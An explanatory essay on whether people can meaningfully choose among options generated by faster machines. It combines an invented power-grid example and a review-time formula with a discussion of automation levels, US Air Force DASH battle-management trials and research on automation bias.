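# Human choice among machine-generated options when the machine is faster than the person

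## How a machine proposes and a person decides

In many kinds of work a computer now searches for possible actions and a person picks one. A navigation program gives a driver several routes. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, asks its user for permission before it deletes a file. The option set is the set of actions that the machine offers the person, and it may contain only one action to approve. The generator is the system that produces, filters and ranks the options.

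People build such systems because a computer can search thousands of possibilities, while a person can notice what the computer leaves out and take responsibility for the result. But a generator can fill a screen in a second, and a person may need several minutes to read it. Someone who runs out of time or patience may approve an action without examining it, and has then made the decision only formally.

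### A running example

In this invented case, an operator in the control room of a regional power grid gets an alarm that a transmission line is carrying more current than it can bear. In ten minutes a protective relay will disconnect, or "trip", the line. The current will then shift to neighbouring lines, which may also overload. A planning program offers the operator twelve switching plans, each a sequence of steps such as opening a breaker at one substation, closing another elsewhere and lowering the output of a power station.

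There are six steps between the alarm and the remedy. The program generates candidate plans, say four thousand. It simulates each one and discards any that would overload another line, which leaves ninety. It ranks the ninety, perhaps by the number of customers who would lose their supply. It shows the operator the first twelve, in some layout and with some of the facts about each. The operator chooses one, or none. If the operator chooses a plan, a person or a machine then carries it out by working the breakers.

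The operator's judgement enters only at the fifth step, so what later looks like a bad choice may have started in any of the four steps before it. Suppose the program filters plans using yesterday's map of the network, which still marks a breaker as out of service although technicians repaired it this morning. If the best plan uses that breaker, the program has already discarded it, and the operator can't choose it, however carefully they compare the twelve plans that remain. The operator also can't choose the best plan if it ranks thirteenth, because the program shows only twelve.

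The decision window is the time between when the options appear and when a choice stops being useful. Here it is shorter than ten minutes, because the program takes time to compute and the breakers take time to move. Review time is how long the operator needs to notice the options, understand and compare them, and choose one.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of how work is divided between a machine and a person comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles with their sensors and mechanical arms, and considered how an operator's task changes with the degree of automation. Later writers mostly use a shortened wording of its ten levels, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard.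 The right-hand column below applies this wording to the invented grid.

| Level | What the machine does | On the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the switching alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of actions | All ninety workable plans appear |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Twelve plans appear |
| 4 | Suggests one action | One plan appears, and the operator works the breakers |
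| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One plan appears with an "approve" button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The plan starts in two minutes unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A message reports the finished switching |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator has to look up what happened |
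| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | A message appears only if the program's rules call for one |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person | The operator has no part |

Levels 2 to 6 concern option sets. Level 2 is rarer than it sounds, because no generator produces every possible action except in small problems. Even the ninety plans are only those that passed a filter. At level 3 the machine openly does part of the deciding, since it rejects seventy-eight plans when it cuts ninety to twelve.

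The step from level 3 to level 4 changes the operator's task from choosing the best of twelve plans to judging whether a single plan is good enough. The operator must now think of any alternatives unaided. At level 5 the machine also carries out the plan, but only if a person approves, which may be called a consent rule. Level 6 replaces this with a veto rule, under which the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time. If the operator is on the telephone and does not respond, the machine does nothing under the consent rule and the line trips, whereas under the veto rule it carries out the plan.

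Real screens do not always fit one row of the table. If the program lists all twelve plans, highlights the first and lets the operator run it with a single key, it is nominally at level 3, but for an operator with forty seconds left it is close to level 5.

### Four functions

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels can differ within one system.

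On the grid, meters collect the readings automatically and software uses them to identify which lines are in danger, so the first two functions are highly automated. Selection is partly automated, because the software offers twelve plans and a person chooses one. The last function may be almost manual if the operator has to send each breaker command separately. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers decide how far to automate each function by considering first the effects on human performance, and then factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do, and can give them new coordination work as well as relieve them of old work.

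The four functions are still coarse for someone designing an option set. "Selecting an action" covers generating, filtering, ranking and choosing, which had to be separated in the grid example.

### How well the scales describe real control rooms

Many researchers hoped that levels of automation would give designers a vocabulary and also let them predict, for each level, how well people would perform, how much they would notice and how hard they would have to work. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the evidence does not support this hope for complex workplaces. They report that such models did little to predict the results of some twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control.

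Their main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which pooled 18 experiments and found regular effects of the degree of automation. Only four of the 18 included participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators. For each of the five, they listed the rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance of the main task, which runs from −1 (performance fell with every step of automation) to +1 (it rose with every step). The correlation was −0.82 in one study, +1 in another and zero in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, the operators' situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next) rose with automation, whereas the usual account predicts a fall.

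Five studies of such different tasks cannot establish that the level of automation makes no difference, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method behind the figures. But the figures are reason enough not to assume that a forecast based on students doing a laboratory task will hold in a control room.

Practitioners have had a simpler problem with the scales, which is that automation in use does not always fit into ordered levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group on flight-deck automation which found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked from less automation to more. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker who had reviewed the scales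 asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. That is weak evidence, but it agrees with the airlines' experience. The scales also leave out questions that designers of a nuclear control room had to settle, such as whether operators should deal with many small automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation.

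In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that every gain in automation takes some control away from the person. He holds that a good design can have a great deal of both automation and human control. For example, surgical robots let surgeons make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. The grid program could do something similar if the operator could type "keep the hospital's feeder live" and get twelve new plans in a second. That version would be more automated than the first while giving the operator more say. According to Shneiderman, even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

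The scales still supply hypotheses to test, and Jamieson and Skraaning allow that the scales' predictions may hold in simple work settings. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens sets out the conventional hypothesis that more automation helps in routine conditions and hurts when the automation fails and a person has to step in. Part of his explanation is that people remember actions they thought of themselves better than actions somebody else supplied, so an operator who has only ever picked from a list may have a weaker grasp of what is going on. Wickens adds that the trade-off is far from inevitable. In work that he and others published in 2010, a higher degree of automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures, and he suggests that clear displays and training for surprises may account for some of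 the difference.

I think the safest claim about the value of the ten levels is the modest one that a designer who works through them has to specify who discards options, who starts the action and how to interpret a lack of response from the person.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writing about such systems often describes a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". The loop is the cycle in which someone or something senses the state of a system, decides what to do and acts on it. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without them, as at levels 1 to 5. A person is on the loop when the machine can finish the cycle by itself while the person watches and may step in, most clearly at level 6. At level 7 the machine informs the operator only after acting, so the operator can at most try to undo the action. Fields use these terms differently, so it helps to ask what happens in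 a given system if the person does nothing.

Some devices act without human approval, such as a relay that trips an overloaded power line. Shneiderman puts airbags and anti-lock brakes in this class, where there is no time for human intervention, and calls for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of on-the-loop jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) explains that a supervisor samples only some of the information about the process, may lose situation awareness, and then has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. In some studies of automated driving, however, it reports that drivers with a reason to stay attentive noticed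 more, probably because they did not have to steer.

A person can be in the loop without evaluating the machine's plan. An operator who presses "approve" without reading the plan is in the loop by definition, because the breakers would not have moved without that approval.

### Three terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. An operator shows this bias by running the first plan on the list only because it comes first.

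A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation. For example, a grid operator makes this error by running a recommended plan that overloads a second line.

An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no signal. For example, a faulty sensor raises no alarm when a second line overheats, and the operator never looks at the meter that would have shown the problem.

### The speed problem in 1960

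*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), an early article on this subject, proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. In one case he spent several hours calculating to make six sets of measurements comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

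In a section of his article headed "Speed Mismatch Between Men and Computers", Licklider wrote that a large computer of the day was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, and he proposed dividing its time among many users. He was not warning about oversight, as a modern reader might assume from the heading. For urgent decisions, he worried that the computer's help would arrive too late. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, sits with a programmer tomorrow and gets the computer's answer next week, long after the battle has ended. Later, discussing whether commanders might talk to computers, he wrote that it would be dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision.

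Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the problem in its present form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960). He was answering people who thought that a machine must always remain under its makers' control. He granted that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but they might understand it only after the machine had finished, and their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but brakes only after the car has hit it.

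Wiener had in mind machines that learn, such as the checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but his argument depends only on the difference in pace. He wrote that one of the chief causes of danger is that people and machines work on different time scales, and that the same trouble arises whichever is faster.

He also saw that a stop button is not enough, because people may be able to switch a machine off without knowing when they should. Similarly, patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but cannot stand, because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. On the grid, the operator can reject all twelve plans at any moment, but that power is of little use without time to find out what is wrong with them.

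Wiener concluded that when an action is too fast and too final for anyone to interfere, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. For the planning program, that means settling the rules for filtering and ranking long before an alarm, because an operator with ten minutes cannot reconsider them.

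## Comparing the time available with the time a choice takes

A designer can estimate before any alarm sounds whether the operator will have time to make the choice the system leaves them. The designer adds up the parts of the review time and compares the total with the decision window. If the total is larger, the operator can't examine every option before choosing, however skilled or careful they are.

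### Adding up the review time

Suppose that the grid operator needs 20 seconds to notice the alarm and turn to the screen, 120 seconds to work out what is happening on the network, 45 seconds to read and judge each switching plan, and 60 seconds to act on the chosen one. These figures are invented. For *n* plans, the review time in seconds is

20 + 120 + 45*n* + 60 = 200 + 45*n*

The relay trips the line 600 seconds after the alarm. The operator has the full 600 seconds if the program computes its plans almost at once and the 60 seconds for acting include the time the breakers take to move.

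Choosing among twelve plans takes 740 seconds, 140 more than the 600 available. Choosing among eight takes 560 seconds, and a ninth would bring the total to 605.

An operator who gets all twelve plans anyway has to save 140 seconds somewhere. If they read down the list at the usual pace, they finish only eight plans, and the last four add nothing to the choice. If they want to see all twelve, they can give each one only 33 seconds and will understand each less well. Skipping the two minutes of orientation would still leave them 20 seconds over, and they would be judging plans without having checked the network's condition. An observer would see only that the operator chose a plan in time, not which of these shortcuts they took.

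Now suppose that the warning comes three minutes before the trip. The operator needs 200 seconds to notice the warning, get oriented and act, but has only 180. Shortening the list of plans doesn't help, because the 200 seconds don't include any time for reading it. Anyone who presses "approve" before the trip has skipped part of the work. The designer has to find an earlier warning, keep the operator well enough informed to get oriented faster, or decide beforehand what the machine does if the operator doesn't answer in time.

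The table gives the number of plans that fit when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Plans that fit in 600 seconds | Plans that fit in 180 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 8 | 0 |
| The program generates plans ten times faster | 8 | 0 |
| Reading a plan takes 22.5 seconds, not 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Orientation takes 60 seconds, not 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Orientation takes 20 seconds, because the operator was already following the network | 11 | 1 |

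A faster program doesn't help here, because the operator was never waiting for it. Clearer plans help a great deal in the ten-minute case but not in the three-minute case, where orientation leaves no time to consider a plan. A shorter orientation would leave time for only one, which the operator could approve or reject but not compare with another.

The formula allows no separate time for comparing plans, so it underestimates the time a choice takes. An operator who compares each new plan only with the best so far makes seven comparisons among eight plans. At five seconds each, these add 35 seconds, bringing the total to 595 seconds, which still just fits in the time available. An operator who compared every pair would make 28 comparisons, which take 140 seconds, and would run out of time. Only six plans fit when every pair is compared.

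Using average times in the formula is also risky. If the average operator needs 560 seconds to compare eight plans, an operator who is 10% slower needs 616 seconds and doesn't finish before the trip. A designer who wants nearly every operator to finish in time has to measure the slower ones, preferably at night and while the telephone is ringing.

### Returning to a process that somebody else was running

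Orientation is the largest fixed part of the sum and the hardest to estimate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why it takes so long. She was writing about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a person had to take over when something went wrong. According to her, operators controlling a process by hand keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about the plant, rather than raw readings, because they will need them for their next actions. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

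Somebody who has to step in quickly has no such half-hour and, Bainbridge wrote, can act only "on the basis of minimum information". Her observation suggests that the two minutes assumed for orientation in the invented example may be too short. The situations differ, because an operator starting a shift had to run a whole plant for hours, whereas the grid operator needs to understand only one line and its neighbours. Bainbridge also gave no measurements of how operators performed when they didn't arrive early. But if orientation took five minutes, a third of her lower figure, the ten-minute window would leave time for only four plans.

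She expected automation to affect the other terms too. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build up this kind of knowledge by acting on a process and seeing the result. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. So if a designer finds that experienced staff read a plan in 45 seconds, that figure may no longer hold once they retire.

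Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. The 20 seconds in the grid example therefore depend on a working audible alarm.

Laboratory work links losing track of a process to slower decisions. In a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the system failed. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Findings like these led researchers to look for levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic that would keep the operator involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such levels in a simulated control task. However, the licensed nuclear operators whom Jamieson and Skraaning studied became more aware as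 automation increased, so designers should measure situation awareness with the actual screens and staff.

Bainbridge suggested different remedies depending on how fast a process fails. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she held that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If operators can safely leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. For failures between these two speeds, people can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised until they need no thought, which requires frequent training on a realistic simulator. On the grid, an operator might lower the output of one power station by an agreed amount. If that took 30 seconds and delayed the trip by seven minutes,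 an operator with a three-minute warning would have nine and a half minutes left, about the same as in the original ten-minute problem.

Bainbridge also pointed out that even with extra time, people can't check in real time whether a computer is following fully specified decision rules correctly, because it can work faster than they can, take more factors into account and apply its criteria more exactly. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. The grid operator is in this position, because nobody can rerun four thousand simulations during an alarm. Forty-five seconds is enough, at best, to judge whether a plan looks reasonable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

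Checking a computer's work can also take more effort than the computer saves. Bainbridge described an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which operators performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer's work. Her paper is a short argument based on industrial plants and cockpits of more than forty years ago, and computers have changed since. But Strauch judged in a later article, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that the problems she described remained unresolved.

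### Why a quick response can mislead

Automated driving is a familiar example of a person returning to a process they were not following. When a car signals its driver to take over, the driver usually has their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds. They take longer to steer steadily again, sometimes half a minute or more, and may swerve around an obstacle before checking whether the next lane is free.

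The first response comes quickly because it requires little knowledge. Gripping a wheel or pressing a brake is a practised movement that a driver can do correctly without knowing where the other cars are. But choosing between braking and changing lanes depends on the traffic, and de Winter and colleagues noted that a driver who has only been supervising may have lost track of it.

Response times can also be misleading about how long grid operators need to understand their options. If the control room's log shows operators pressing "approve" 15 seconds after the plans appear, it records only how soon they pressed the button, not whether 15 seconds was enough to understand the plans. To estimate orientation time, an experimenter could interrupt operators during other work, give them 30, 60, 120 or 240 seconds with the network display, and then ask them to choose a plan. The time to enter into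 the formula is the delay after which the choices stop improving. Figures from driving can't replace this measurement because a driver needs to understand a stretch of road, while a grid operator needs to understand a sequence of switching steps.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

Since 2025 the United States Air Force has been testing programs that generate options far faster than its staff can, in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, software teams from the Air Force and several companies write planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, use the tools in simulated combat.

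The Air Force's DASH-1 sprint, in April 2025, dealt with deciding which actions are possible and permissible against something a battle manager has spotted. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an article for the Air Force's own press service, that average decision time fell seven-fold with software tools and that the software's errors were on par with those of people. The battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Henley mentions no group that worked in the opposite order.

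In DASH-2, in July 2025, programs matched weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that a program took roughly eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the staff took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 0.8 seconds per plan for the program and 320 for the staff, which matches the factor of 400 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

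Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible for the trials, gave a much smaller figure. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports him saying that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. Claude's times give a factor of 120 (16 minutes divided by eight seconds), ignoring the number of plans. Ohlund may have been timing a different stretch of the work or averaging over several programs, but neither officer's published remarks explain the difference.

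The factor of 400 also compares two different kinds of work. People examine a plan as they make it, so their 320 seconds include a good deal of checking, while the program's 0.8 seconds include no checking by a person. If a battle manager spends only 30 seconds reading each of the ten plans, the job takes 308 seconds, or about 31 a plan. The machine-assisted team would still be about ten times faster than the unaided staff, but making the program ten times faster would shorten the job only from 308 seconds to 301.

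In a one-hour experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems. At 30 seconds a solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to read one program's output. Reading the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would take two and a half hours. With 20 problems in an hour, the person has three minutes for each, which is enough to read six solutions and leaves no time for noticing, orientation or acting.

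Nobody expected battle managers to read everything. Ohlund said that the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and DefenseScoop describes ranked lists of weapons, often with reasons. But when a person can read only six of 300 solutions, the ranking determines which 98 per cent go unread.

The officers have noticed their own role changing. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "on the loop" for when the computer makes, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations and a person makes some final decisions. In the more usual sense that person is still in the loop, but Ohlund's usage reflects how little may be left to decide by then. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the trials, said in the same article that people will always make the final decision, and that a great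 many available decisions are arriving "faster and faster".

A large supply of options has a benefit. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model of these decisions, told DefenseScoop that he wants software to give battle managers "a rich set of options" to counterbalance human biases. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, said he would automatically think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but a space sensor might do the job without putting a crew at risk. One such suggestion could be more useful to him than a dozen variations on the plan he had in mind. It may also take him much longer to judge, since he said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The reading time in the formula is therefore likely to be longest for options a person would not have thought of.

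A generator can also be slower than its user, for example when it has to simulate ground combat. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports that parallel processing allowed a complete analysis in reasonable time for some scenarios. For others it suggests an "anytime" algorithm, which has a usable answer whenever somebody stops it and improves that answer if left running. The commander could then start reading early, but a better plan might appear after the choice. The paper does not settle how best to group the results for the commander.

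### How many of the plans would have worked

The time needed to review a plan depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong and how hard any error is to spot. The Air Force's statements about DASH-2's accuracy differ. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. She adds that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Ohlund likewise said the error rates were comparable to human error. Claude was more reserved, telling reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

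These statements can all be true if the staff also produced many unworkable plans, but none of the three gave the staff's error rate. The higher figure of 90 per cent was also a projection. In testing, the program reached 70 per cent, which would make about three of every ten plans on the screen invalid.

In Claude's example, a program might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor even though the weather is cloudy. Such a plan can look sensible, with a suitable aircraft, a weapon in range and the right target. To find the fault, the battle manager has to think of the weather, look it up and know how cloud affects that sensor. As Breaking Defense remarked, subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. Thirty seconds would probably not be enough for this, so the estimate of 50 hours for reading one program's output may well be too low.

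In DASH-3, under way in September 2025, the programs drew up longer courses of action, such as routing a bomber with its refuelling and air-defence support. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that only 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The programs needed less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent. This is the strongest result in the series, and it reverses the worry from DASH-2, because the unreliable plans came from people.

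Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. One junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare, which some of the problems involved. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the human participants often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The company behind the best program had carefully prepared the same material, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

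The 97 per cent figure is for the best program, and Henley does not give the results of the others. Because of limits in the simulation, the organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, and Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus. So the result doesn't establish that the programs had overcome the kind of error that Claude described after DASH-2.

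If 97 plans in 100 are sound, an operator who approves the first one unread will usually be right, and reviewing plans is useful only if it catches the other three. The published figures do not show how often participants caught a bad plan or rejected a good one. Neither rate can be inferred from the 48 per cent figure, because making a plan under pressure is a different task from judging a finished one.

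Some plans needed fixing before anyone could use them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH-3 as a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. The review time for such a plan has to include fixing it, which may take far longer than reading it.

### What the later trials add

In May 2026 the Air Force joined tools for three successive decisions in a larger trial. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and completed five or six in that time with the tool. His account is more useful here than the factor of 400 because it covers the whole job. By his figures, each tasking still took about eight to twelve minutes. If the tools were about as fast as those in DASH-3, which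 made plans in under a minute, people took up most of that time. The account is one person's recollection in an official statement, but it suggests that the team as a whole worked five or six times as fast.

All these numbers come from the service that ran the trials, and most are preliminary. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the May data was still "ongoing". In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an article on the July 2026 DASH trial, Henley quotes an Air Force researcher who says that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's cognitive resources, but she gives no figures for speed or accuracy. As of October 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have published a full evaluation of any trial in the series that includes the number of participants, the order of the runs and the scoring method.

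"We're not professional scientists," Zall said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), adding that his team was trying to apply the scientific method. Air Force human-performance researchers collected data on how the operators worked and on their workload. If those data include how long each battle manager looked at a plan before accepting it, the Air Force could replace the 30-second guess with a measurement.

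## Why people accept a wrong option

People may accept a bad plan even when they have time to examine it and could easily find the evidence against it. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, often in simulated cockpits, where an experimenter can make a computer give wrong advice while another instrument shows the correct reading.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In an experiment published in 1992 by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of these pilots followed the advice, whereas 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Some pilots would probably have chosen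 the wrong engine anyway, so the automated checklist seems to have raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that also measured omission errors. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and a map, and had to press a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six other points.

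Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The aid still did more good than harm, since students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the errors on unannounced events and wrong instructions, but students would have made an average of five more errors overall.

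The students underestimated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. In a second experiment with 144 students, those who worked in pairs made about as many errors as those who worked alone.

The size of the bias varies from one task to another, even when the tasks are much alike. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites two earlier experiments in which a computer diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system and was sometimes wrong. In one, 21 per cent of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75 per cent in the other.

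### Failing to check, and checking without noticing

People could follow wrong advice because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it but trust the machine more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by removing the need to look for the evidence. Seventy students imagined flying a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The experimenters told the students how reliable the computer and the gauges were, varied those figures over 18 choices, and asked each time which engine they would shut down.

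The students mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. On average they showed no preference for the computer, although some leaned towards it throughout and others towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they saw. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on comparing a busy joystick task with a questionnaire.

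In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention links automation bias with complacency, the habit of monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In their account, a person with several tasks shifts attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The person is then slow to notice a failing autopilot, and also accepts a recommendation without opening the screen that would show it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices.

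Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of mammogram reading in which wrong computer suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the least experienced followed the suggestions more often. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Researchers have also found automation bias in people doing only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

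Jovchevski and colleagues call the two explanations that Skitka tested weak and strong automation bias. Weak bias is following the machine without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong bias is following the machine despite being aware of that evidence. Suppose the first switching plan on the grid operator's list relies on a breaker that is out of service. An operator who runs the plan without opening the breaker's status page shows weak bias. One who opens the page, sees that the breaker is out of service, and runs the plan anyway, trusting the program over the page, shows strong bias.

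On one account, weak bias is a kind of negligence, and strong bias is giving up one's judgement to something that has not earned that authority. The military example given is from the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

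Weak bias appears to be the more common form, at least in the laboratory. In the life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues reviewed, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not checked all the readings needed to verify it, and only a minority of those who had checked them all accepted it. Manzey and colleagues also found signs that some people open the right reading but do not take in what it shows, a third route that they compare to "looking but not seeing".

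This complicates the distinction between weak and strong bias, because such a person has looked at the evidence without taking it in. It also limits what a designer can learn from a log. If the control room's log shows that the operator opened the breaker's status page before running the plan, the operator may have overruled the warning or may never have noticed it. A larger warning could help an operator who didn't notice it, but not one who saw it and trusted the program more.

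### When there was no chance to check

Either form of bias requires that the person could have found the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this condition to reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war approved targets from Lavender, a program that produced lists of suspected combatants, after only a few seconds on each. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to the wrongful use of the program rather than to automation bias.

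The facts of the Lavender case are disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the program's use reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted. Whoever is right, people can accept a wrong option because they lack time rather than because they are biased. A grid operator who approves the first of twelve plans because only three minutes remain may not be biased, and training them to be more sceptical would not give them more time.

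### What makes wrong advice more persuasive

High reliability is one of the main reasons people accept a wrong option. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users of a reliable machine rarely see it fail. If the grid program recommends a bad plan 3 per cent of the time and the operator uses it once a week, the first bad plan will come after 33 weeks on average, and by then accepting the plan may have become a habit.

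According to Manzey and colleagues, seeing a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of successes does. In the life-support experiments they reviewed, people who had never experienced a wrong diagnosis, for example in training, were the most likely to accept one without checking it.

Repetition and difficulty also raise the risk that people will accept a wrong option. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments with programs that recommend a complete decision for a person to accept or overrule. People's overreliance grew with repeated use. Fatigue from a long session can't fully explain this, because overreliance also grew when people used the program in short sessions over a longer period.

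In two other studies, participants could often judge when to follow the program in easy decisions but relied on it far too much in difficult ones. Zhang and Reicherts explain that a bare recommendation does little to help an uncertain person understand the problem, so the person has almost no basis for disagreeing. Yet people usually buy such a program for help with difficult decisions. The grid operator can judge the program's plans better on an ordinary afternoon with one overloaded line than during a storm with five lines in trouble, when the operator most needs help.

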